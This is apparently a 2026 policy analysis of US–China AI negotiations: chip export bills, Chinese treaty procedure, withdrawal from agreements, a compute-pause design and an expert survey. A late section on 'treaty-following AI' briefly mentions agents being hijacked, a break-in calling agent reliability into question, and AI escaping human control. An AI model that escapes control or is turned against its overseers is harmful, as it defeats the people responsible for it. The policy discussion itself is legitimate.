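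### Taking chips out of the negotiation

A president can currently loosen chip controls without Congress, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would end much of that freedom. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the bill, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present. Khawam describes two levels of control in the version the committee approved.

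Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The department would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the President could not waive the ban. The bill would also cancel existing licences.

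The notice procedure copies the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the 1970s, and none has blocked a sale. Khawam thinks the useful oversight happens earlier, when the State Department consults the committees in private and usually waits if a senior member objects. But this depends on the administration's cooperation, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection. An administration that opposed the chip law would have even less reason to wait.

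A flat ban blocks sales without Congress having to find the votes against each one. Khawam objects that a ban can outlast the circumstances that justified it, because Congress may never repeal it. The same rigidity would remove an incentive that the President could offer China in negotiations. If Beijing offered inspections of its data centres in return for Blackwell chips, the President would have to ask Congress to change the law before accepting.

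Some of the bill's opponents called it an attack on presidential authority, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed that description. The constitutional objection is weak, because Congress has used its power over foreign commerce this way before. A 1998 law reversed a more relaxed policy and moved commercial satellites onto the list of defence goods, because Congress feared that China was gaining American technology.

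#### The December defence bill

Supporters of the chip bills attached them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. House Republicans released the text five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

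The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. According to former Biden official Chris McGuire, it would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. At least for rented computing power, that would fill the gap that made the June letter to Anthropic so questionable. McGuire has long argued for stricter controls, so he had no obvious reason to overstate how far the bill had been softened.

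The two other measures deal with smuggling and equipment. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, would require advanced chips to include location tracking and exporters to report any diversion. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0. The tracking rule could also help verify a compute cap. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China. McGuire said the defence bill contained a milder version that would still block several important tools.

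China objected to these measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American industry groups also lobbied against them, though Anthropic did not. The measures gained support late in the year as Congress examined China's access to American chips and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

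The chip provisions were not yet law on 8 December. A previous attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The 2026 measures had got further, because they were in the text the House was about to consider.

They would limit what the President could offer China, but would not necessarily stop the current talks, which exclude chips. They would do more to hinder a larger bargain. The President could still offer H200 licences, subject to notice, but Chinese demand for that chip has been modest. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but the bill would forbid it.

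Passing a law does not guarantee that the President will enforce it. Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or face a ban, but Trump repeatedly put off the deadline in 2025 while Republicans did little more than express frustration, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. A president who ignored a chip ban would face the same Congress, and it might again be hard to find anyone with the right to sue.

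### What the Congress elected in 2026 can change

Members elected in November 2026 take office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. If the defence bill becomes law in December, the Blackwell ban would last until about June 2028, some seven months before Trump's term ends. Until then, the new Congress would receive the notices of proposed chip sales, and it would have to decide whether to extend the ban.

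The majority party in each house decides which bills reach a vote and chooses the committee chairs, who call hearings and issue most subpoenas. It could summon Bessent to explain the Shenzhen understanding, or put conditions on the Treasury's budget. The letter procedure in the Case-Zablocki Act depends less on election results, because the senior member of the minority can use it too.

Which party controls Congress would probably affect chip policy less than dialogue with China. Republicans wrote most of the chip bills, and Democrats supported them. During Xi's visit, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump of negotiating away export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set the policy by law. Democrats have also supported talks more vocally than Republicans have. Many Democrats would probably welcome an incident channel but oppose a trade of chips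 for safety, which is close to Singer's position.

Republicans have also become less deferential. In 2025 a spokesperson for Senator Jim Banks told Axios that he "trusts the president's judgment" on China. By December 2026 Banks was championing the ban on Blackwell sales.

An AI treaty is likely to be hard to get through the Senate whichever party wins the next elections. It would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and neither party has held that many seats since January 1967, so it would need substantial support from both. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes a request from Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models. Even if all 17 voted for the resulting treaty, the President would need 50 more votes.

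An ordinary law usually needs seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, plus a majority in the House, and its supporters could attach it to a bill that members are reluctant to defeat, such as the defence bill. Such a bill can cover many subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes divisions on the State Department, intelligence, water projects and forests.

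The same tactic discourages a president from vetoing restrictions on a deal, because the veto would also reject everything else in the bill. Trump did veto a defence bill in December 2020, over provisions unrelated to China. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term.

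## Who can commit China, and by what procedure?

The leaders of the Communist Party decide whether China accepts an agreement with the United States, and state institutions then give that decision legal form. The legal steps determine which ministries must agree to a text and whether anyone outside the government sees it.

### Who makes a treaty

Under the constitution, China's central government (the State Council) concludes treaties and agreements with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's annual meetings, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The President then ratifies them but has no discretion, because the constitution ties this act to the Standing Committee's decision, as NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) shows. Xi Jinping's real power over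 treaties comes from his other posts, as head of the Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (1990) allows China to conclude an agreement in the name of the state, the government or a single department, and sets out three procedures that can follow signature.

| Route | Which agreements | Who decides |
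|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Political treaties; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; texts that depart from Chinese law; texts the parties agree to ratify; some others | Standing Committee, then the President |
| Approval | Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council |
| Filing only | The rest | No further decision; the State Council or the Foreign Ministry records the text |

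A ministry may decide by itself to sign an agreement within its remit. If the matter is of major importance or involves another department's work, the State Council must decide.

More detailed regulations on concluding treaties took effect on 1 January 2023. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) describes 36 articles that mainly govern the State Council and its departments and set time limits for each step. Government lawyers must review a text before anyone signs it, and they consult the Ministry of Justice if it conflicts with Chinese law or an existing treaty. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), officials should also report treaties that involve "vital national interests" to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them.

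The 1990 treaty law appears to be unchanged. The Chinese legislature's plan to 2028 lists 130 projects, and none of them revises the law, according to a translation by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. Cao (2026), in *Focus on laws related to foreign affairs*, also described this year's agenda without mentioning a revision. The Standing Committee can add projects to its plan, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

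The treaty law covers treaties, agreements and other documents "of the nature of a treaty or agreement". A political commitment seems to fall outside it, so the Chinese side probably needed none of these steps for the dialogue and incident channel announced in September.

### Three AI agreements under these rules

A binding agreement on an incident channel would probably need approval from the State Council but not from the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration could not sign it on its own authority, because notices about AI accidents would also concern the Foreign Ministry, the industry ministry and the police. The legislature would have to ratify the agreement if it conflicted with Chinese law, for example by requiring officials to hand over data that the secrecy laws protect.

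The treaty law could also help with the ambiguous Chinese word for "incident", because it allows the parties to write agreements on specific technical matters in a single widely used language. Bilateral agreements are normally written in both countries' languages, with equal authority, so a dispute over the word could remain even after translation.

A binding pledge on human control of military decisions would more likely go to the Standing Committee for ratification. The law requires ratification of treaties of friendship, peace treaties and similar treaties "of a political nature", and a pledge about how the armed forces use AI could reasonably count as one. Even if it did not, the two governments could agree to require ratification.

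A limit on compute would almost certainly need ratification if it let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The official English translation of the 1990 law requires ratification for agreements "inconsistent with" Chinese laws. The Chinese text, which prevails, also covers agreements whose provisions merely differ from those laws. A compute limit with such inspections would also involve vital national interests on any ordinary reading, so it would have to be reported to the Central Committee first.

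### Would the legislature refuse?

The Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject an agreement that Xi supports. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) puts foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". A central leading body for foreign affairs sets the strategy and supervises how the state carries it out. The Party's leaders also approve the legislature's five-year plans. In China, the people who authorise the signing of a treaty also control the legislature, whereas an American president may sign a treaty that the Senate then refuses.

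The formal step of ratification need not delay an agreement for long. Xinhua reported that on 25 August 2026 Vice Foreign Minister Hua Chunying presented the Standing Committee with the State Council's request to ratify an extradition treaty with Hungary. Two days later, it reported, the committee's leaders heard a report on the treaty and sent a draft decision forward. Within a single four-day session in June 2025, the Standing Committee ratified a convention creating an international mediation organisation, according to NPC Observer. Neither text was as sensitive as a limit on AI would be.

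In its opinion on the draft Foreign Relations Law, the legislature's constitutional office reported that China had joined more than 500 multilateral conventions and concluded over 20,000 bilateral treaties, and that nobody had found one that violated the constitution. The office credits the checks that officials make before China commits itself. These figures do not show how many drafts officials changed or abandoned. If China turns down an AI agreement, it will most likely do so at that earlier stage, because a ministry objects or the leadership loses interest, and Washington may never learn the reason.

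Even after ratifying an agreement, China might not fully carry it out. The Foreign Relations Law commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but provides that carrying them out "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". A Chinese ministry could cite this clause to keep inspectors out of a data centre. China would still be in breach of the agreement, because international law does not generally accept a country's own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

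### Too many ministries

Getting agreement within the government is harder than winning a vote in the legislature. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI and finds that none has both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over the others.

| Body | Main power over AI | Known part in talks with Washington |
|---|---|---|
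| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy; little technical staff | Led in Geneva, 2024 |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Reported the September 2026 talks, held under the trade mechanism |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clearance of AI services, algorithms, online content | Supported the Geneva delegation |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Supported the Geneva delegation |
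| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning and investment in data centres | Supported the Geneva delegation |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Supported the Geneva delegation |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, network security, intelligence | None announced |

These bodies answer to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the Cyberspace Administration. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees planning and science, while another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees industry. He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, is responsible for finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. He can take a proposal to Xi, but he cannot order the Cyberspace Administration to respond to an American alert.

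The lead has changed since 2024, but it is easy to read too much into this. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the Geneva talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Foreign Ministry still had the lead on 19 May 2026, when its spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the official announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. By September, as Global Times reported, the talks had moved to the trade mechanism.

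One explanation is that Beijing now sees AI as something to bargain over, along with tariffs and chips. Another is that it matched the American side, where Trump had put Bessent in charge. The second needs fewer assumptions about Chinese thinking. Either way, the Foreign Ministry keeps a legal role. The 1990 law requires other departments to consult it on drafts in the government's name and makes it responsible for the formalities of bringing a treaty into force.

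The rest of the delegation may reveal more than its leader. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China has capable testers at places such as Shanghai AI Lab, but its nearest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. The association's members could explain a dangerous test result to the Americans but could not commit the government to act on it.

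### Is the army bound by what civilians sign?

Under international law, a binding agreement would commit China as a state, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But the PLA is the Party's army, and the State Council does not command it. An office of the Central Military Commission manages the PLA's relations with foreign forces, as Sbragia and Allen (2022) describe in *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*. The Foreign Relations Law also puts the commission, not the Foreign Ministry, in charge of international military exchanges.

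The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, covers diplomacy connected with the military and places defence under the state's unified leadership. In practice, military subjects require the backing of both the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which the legislature's plan lists as joint sponsors of bills on the militia, defence mobilisation and serving officers. An agreement on autonomous weapons would presumably need the backing of both as well.

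A promise about drones that He Lifeng accepted would therefore mean little to a PLA commander until the commission turned it into orders. Xi can issue those orders himself. *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he signed an order in January 2026 introducing new regulations on military theory, effective 1 March. He could use the same instrument to require human approval for certain attacks, although these regulations did not concern weapons limits.

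Senior officers may have little power to resist Xi. A series of dismissals has reduced the Central Military Commission to its smallest size in decades. An article in the Japanese foreign affairs journal Gaiko (2025) interprets this as a sign that Xi has tightened his personal control over the military, and rejects the view that the army is turning against the Party. Outsiders can see very little of these struggles, so any interpretation is uncertain. If the article is right, a commitment from Xi himself carries more weight than one signed by a civilian minister.

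Bessent claimed in November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xi had the authority to commit the PLA immediately. But no published order shows that he did, and the Pentagon could not use an unpublished one as evidence.

### What Beijing can make its laboratories do

An agreement would not automatically give Chinese officials a rule to enforce against companies. Zhao Jianwen (2010), in *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位* ("The status of international treaties in China's legal system"), writes that some treaties apply directly in China, while others take effect only through domestic legislation. Zhao argues that treaties rank below the constitution and above ordinary laws, but says Chinese law had not settled the question. Even a treaty that applied directly would probably lack details needed to enforce a limit on compute, such as who measures a training run and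 what the penalty is.

Beijing could supply those details more easily than Washington. The State Council can issue regulations itself, and the legislature's plan allows for unlisted laws on the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". A Chinese laboratory would have little hope of overturning the rule in court, whereas an American one would have a strong case against a cap that Congress had not authorised.

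The Chinese government already has several ways to put pressure on AI companies. Asia Society describes the Cyberspace Administration's filing and registration system as the main clearance for generative AI services, and says that developers of the underlying large models are subject to security assessments. The Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security. Officials responsible for industry influence the supply of computing equipment and the purchase of foreign chips for state systems, and the planning commission has intervened when AI firms tried to restructure overseas.

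These powers would help Beijing enforce some promises better than others. Officials can stop a public service when a company files it, but a company could finish a very large training run before it had any service to file. A compute cap would need a permit issued before training began. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. Beijing could order them to stop a training run in Malaysia, but it would need the Malaysian government's consent to inspect the data center.

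Companies do not always comply readily, even with the central government. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023, has a mandate to reduce large technology firms' private stores of data. Firms reportedly resisted even its early attempts to list the data they held. They could also resist a count of their advanced chips, especially if they had smuggled some of them. Local officials who had paid for a data centre might not be eager to help with the count either.

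Models whose weights are already public are the hardest to control. Beijing could remove them from Chinese websites and order their developers to stop supporting them, but it could not recall copies that people had downloaded. For future models, the authorities could forbid a laboratory to publish the weights, or make publication depend on a safety test. The Commerce Ministry might also treat publication as an export that needs a licence, though this would be a large step for a country whose AI companies have built their foreign following on open models.

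## Would an agreement outlast the leaders who made it?

President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will decide whether to keep any AI agreement with China. Xi Jinping faces no term limit, so the more predictable risk is a reversal by the United States. Chinese negotiators have a recent example in the Paris Agreement on climate change. *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs* recounts that the United States left the agreement under Trump, rejoined it under Joe Biden and left again after Trump returned to office.

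### How each form ends

A government can end a political commitment by announcing that it will no longer keep it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, this does not breach international law, even if the government ignores a withdrawal clause in the text. The United States or China could end the September plan for an incident channel this way, or could leave messages unanswered.

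Most binding agreements have an exit clause, and many require notice. The parties can also agree to end the agreement at any time. If the text has no exit clause, the rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has not ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Under those rules, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the agreement implies a right to leave, and it must give 12 months' notice.

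A serious breach by one side can free the other from the agreement. A fundamental change of circumstances can also do so, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were essential to their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a limit on AI might meet this test if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That argument looks weak, because people who write about such limits already expect outsiders to catch up. A government that wants to be able to withdraw for this reason would be safer with a clause that says so.

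### Who decides in Washington?

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. Lawyers generally agree that a president who has the power to make a political commitment or a sole executive agreement alone can also end it alone. Congress can write exit terms into the law that authorises a congressional-executive agreement. Scholars disagree about whether a president alone may leave an agreement that Congress approved after signature, as it did with SALT I.

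In the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in ending treaties. Presidents began to act alone in 1899, and this became normal practice. The United States has unilaterally left more than a hundred treaties, according to Persuasion's *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?*

The leading case arose from relations with China. President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing, and members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, and only because it followed from recognising Beijing. The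 ruling left Carter's withdrawal in place but did not establish that presidents may always end treaties without Congress.

In 2020 the Justice Department claimed a broader presidential power to leave treaties than Carter had needed. Congress had required the administration to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. Trump gave notice without waiting. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the power to leave a treaty belongs exclusively to the President, because only the President executes treaties and speaks to foreign governments. On this view, Congress could not even lengthen the withdrawal process from six months to ten. Such opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts.

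In 2023, Congress rejected that position for one treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the President may not withdraw from it without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. The law also forbids spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees.

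If a president defied this law, Powell's objection would not apply, because Congress has now taken a formal position. The Congressional Research Service thinks a greater obstacle would be finding someone with the right to sue. An early version of the bill had a process for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but the final version did not.

Congress could attach a similar clause to an AI agreement. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, goes further in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, arguing that Congress should take part in withdrawing from agreements it did much to create, and even from political ones such as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. But a president can stop cooperating without leaving an agreement. While remaining in NATO, Trump has withdrawn troops from Germany and cast doubt on whether he would defend other members.

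### Four agreements the United States left

Presidents sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to the Senate for consent, but not the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of land-based American and Soviet missiles.

| Agreement | Form | US approval | How long the US took part | How the US left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
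| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment, in the Obama administration's view | President; Congress failed to block it | About two and a half years | Trump announced the exit in May 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | President | Four years, then nearly five more | Exits took effect in November 2020 and January 2026 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Article II treaty | Two thirds of the Senate, then the President | Nearly 30 years | George W. Bush gave six months' notice; exit in June 2002 |
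| INF Treaty, 1987 | Article II treaty | Two thirds of the Senate, then the President | 31 years | Trump gave six months' notice; exit in August 2019 |

Senate approval did not slow withdrawal, although at first sight it seems to have made agreements last a quarter of a century longer. Bush and Trump each took six months to leave a Senate-approved treaty, and neither asked the Senate. Leaving the Paris Agreement took longer because its members could not give notice until three years after it took effect, and then had to wait another year. It took effect on 4 November 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Withdraw from the Paris Agreement?* (2016). Trump announced his decision to leave in June 2017, but the exit clause kept the United States in the agreement until November 2020. He could still ignore the agreement's aims in the meantime.

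The lifespans of the four agreements are also hard to compare. Both missile treaties date from the Cold War, when both major American parties broadly supported arms control with Moscow. Obama made the Iran deal and joined the Paris Agreement over strong Republican opposition, and a Republican won the next election. A president who can get 67 votes in the Senate already has support from both parties, and that support may be why the agreement lasts. Trump ended three of the four, so the table also largely reflects one president's habits.

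A list of abandoned agreements leaves out those that survived, such as the 1963 Moscow hotline, which served the US and Soviet governments for the rest of the Cold War without Senate approval. The Senate did approve the Open Skies Treaty, but the United States withdrew less than 19 years after it took effect.

A much larger study, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, did find that Article II treaties stayed in force longer than executive agreements, even after allowing for subject, partner country and president. It covered 7,966 US agreements from 1982 to 2012 and used the statistical methods medical researchers use to compare patient survival. Nyarko thinks that a president who accepts the political difficulty of going to the Senate shows other countries a stronger commitment. The study covers only binding agreements, so it doesn't show how long a political commitment like the Iran deal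 is likely to last.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko treats agreements as failures when they end on their planned dates. In a random sample that included 76 American agreements, executive agreements were more likely to have fixed terms and to deal with uncertain conditions. Koremenos's example is the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil wanted to keep its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept quotas for a few years because they knew they would renegotiate them, which they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

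Koremenos's objection is serious and applies strongly to AI, because neither government can know in 2026 which systems will be dangerous in 2032 or which country will lead. A series of short-term agreements might keep the two countries cooperating longer than one permanent agreement that soon became outdated.

### A plan for ending a pause

In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks when countries should relax a cap on the compute used to train AI. Finke assumes a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, with China and the NATO countries as members. The paper first reviews how earlier agreements end, including the START nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear non-proliferation and prohibition treaties, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the agreements to protect the ozone layer. None of them sets a condition for ending the whole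 treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke then grades seven possible arrangements as low, medium or high on four qualities: how well they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but five years can pass without AI becoming any safer. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but experts may disagree about how much progress is enough. The grades are one researcher's judgments, and negotiators could reasonably change several of them.

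The recommended agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members had not accepted any conditions by then, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

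Finke's proposal borrows from the ozone agreements, in which governments first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. It reverses the order, setting limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. The proposal is weakest in the fifth year, when each member could refuse an extension. Companies that expected a refusal could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models.

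Requiring "extraordinary events" for withdrawal would do little to restrain a determined government. The ABM Treaty had the same requirement, and President George W. Bush met it by citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. Other members may dispute such a claim, as many did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but North Korea did not return.

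### What could each side build in six months?

Suppose the United States and China pause large training runs, and either can leave on six months' notice. Both could still build data centres during the pause. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned centre that would use a gigawatt of power would take 12 months.

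If both sides need four months to build, the side that receives the notice can be ready before the pause ends, so leaving first brings no advantage. If building takes 12 months, whether leaving first helps depends on what the leaver did before giving notice. If China secretly began building six months before giving notice, its centre would be ready on the day the pause ended. An American company that started when the notice arrived would finish six months later.

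In general, let *N* be the notice period, *B* the building time and *p* the months of secret preparation before the notice, with *p* no longer than *B*. The leaver can start training after max(*N*, *B* − *p*) months and the other side after max(*N*, *B*). The difference is the leaver's head start, which cannot exceed *B* − *N*. The table uses the 12-month building time.

| Notice | Secret preparation | Leaver ready after notice | Other side ready after notice | Head start |
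|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | None | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | None |

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If secret preparation gave the country leaving an agreement a six-month head start, and each month of head start were worth a month of progress, a Chinese exit would nearly erase that lead and an American exit would almost double it. Each government would therefore have a reason to prepare in case the other did. Either might then discover the other's preparations, take them as a plan to leave, and give notice first.

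A 12-month notice period would remove that incentive for a data centre of this size, but it would also hold the members back while an outsider caught up. Finke chose four months with that danger in mind. Negotiators could set two notice periods, a short one for a proven threat from outside and a long one for every other reason.

An agreement could also let inspectors monitor construction. If they noticed a new site within a month and the other side responded at once, the head start would shrink to about a month, however long the notice period was. Under Plan A, both countries would keep building large data centres during the pause and have them ready when it ended, although the side with more chips would still have the advantage.

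Equal notice periods can also favour one country. If export controls meant that China needed 18 months to equip a data centre and the United States needed 12, the United States would gain a six-month lead from a withdrawal, even without secret preparation.

### What else could keep a promise in place?

Domestic law can outlast the agreement it implements. If Congress wrote a compute cap into a statute, the cap would remain law after a president left the agreement, because repealing it takes another Act of Congress. American companies would still face the cap unless the president declined to enforce it. Congress would probably want the cap to lapse if China left, since otherwise American companies would be slowing down alone.

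Installed monitoring equipment makes leaving an agreement more conspicuous. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in a declared data centre would have to disconnect the equipment, and the other side would know within hours or days. As Koremenos notes, monitoring lets parties answer a breach in kind even if their agreement sets no punishment. Some researchers would go further and give each country a digital key to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt training by withholding its key. Finke assumes no such system will exist. Even if it did, a government could try to build a secret data centre that needed no foreign key.

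The two sides could also divide a large bargain into small exchanges. Washington might license chips for three months at a time and renew the licences only if Chinese data centres passed inspection. If either side stopped, the other would lose three months' benefit. This works less well for things a government cannot take back, such as chips already in China or training methods that American companies have published.

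The ability to respond when the other side stops cooperating matters even while a treaty is in force. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia remained a party until the treaty expired in 2026, but after the suspension the United States went without the inspections it had bargained for. An AI agreement would be safer if Washington could promptly restore export controls, and Beijing its own trade restrictions, when the other side stopped cooperating. The threat of these measures would weaken if one country gained such a large lead in AI that it no longer feared them.

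An incident channel needs fewer of these supports, because a new president would gain almost nothing by closing it. Even as a political commitment, it is more likely than a pause to survive a change of leader.

### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article, proposes that governments design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If an official told such an agent to start a training run above an agreed cap, the agent would refuse. This might let each government trust the other's agents with less intrusive inspection.

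Each side would still have to check that the other's agents worked this way and that the other had no unrestricted agents elsewhere. The proposal covers agents that governments use, but private companies train most frontier models. It also depends on agents obeying reliably, which the Hugging Face break-in calls into question. The article concedes that attackers could hijack agents and that developers struggle to make agents respect any set of constraints.

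Even an agent that obeyed the treaty perfectly would not prevent a lawful exit. Once the notice period ended, the agent would carry out an order to start a training run that the treaty had forbidden. It would be most useful during the notice period, when a government leaving the treaty has the strongest reason to cheat.

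## How likely is an agreement, according to negotiators, analysts and forecasters?

In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked thirteen experts what an official US–China dialogue on AI could achieve. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks. ChinaTalk published the results in September, shortly before the Washington summit.

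Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding in Lima. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open source software, the freely shared code that organisations in both countries run. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software, but notes that the repairs would need close cooperation.

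Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the AI safety and Track II group considered nearly every topic more feasible and more urgent than the officials did. This may be partly because people in Track II talks meet Chinese experts who chose to come and can agree with them without permission, while the officials had spent years arguing over texts with a government. The officials are probably the better judges of what a government dialogue can achieve, though none of them had yet seen the talks that began in New York that month.

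Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The officials had rated only the last of these above 50%, so they thought even the most attractive new subjects were more likely to fail than to succeed. They had also rated software repair above 50%, but it is missing from the combined list, presumably because the experts thought it less valuable or the Track II group thought it less feasible.

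The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. On a five-point scale, 50% presumably corresponds to an average of 3. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 5, the average would have risen by 0.43 points, or about 11 percentage points, enough to move a borderline topic above 50%. Kimmel also recruited the officials from professional contacts, and the second group from contacts and referrals. All the officials were American, so their ratings include a guess about what Beijing would accept. The survey is useful mainly as a record of how little some experienced negotiators expect, and they were rating progress in talks, which is easier to achieve than a signed agreement.

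### What the two governments have led people to expect

Neither government's negotiators have publicly put odds on an agreement. Treasury Secretary Bessent has promised an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, but no binding text.

President Trump has spoken against anything stronger than the alert system. When he agreed to it in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) quotes other remarks from the same week. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

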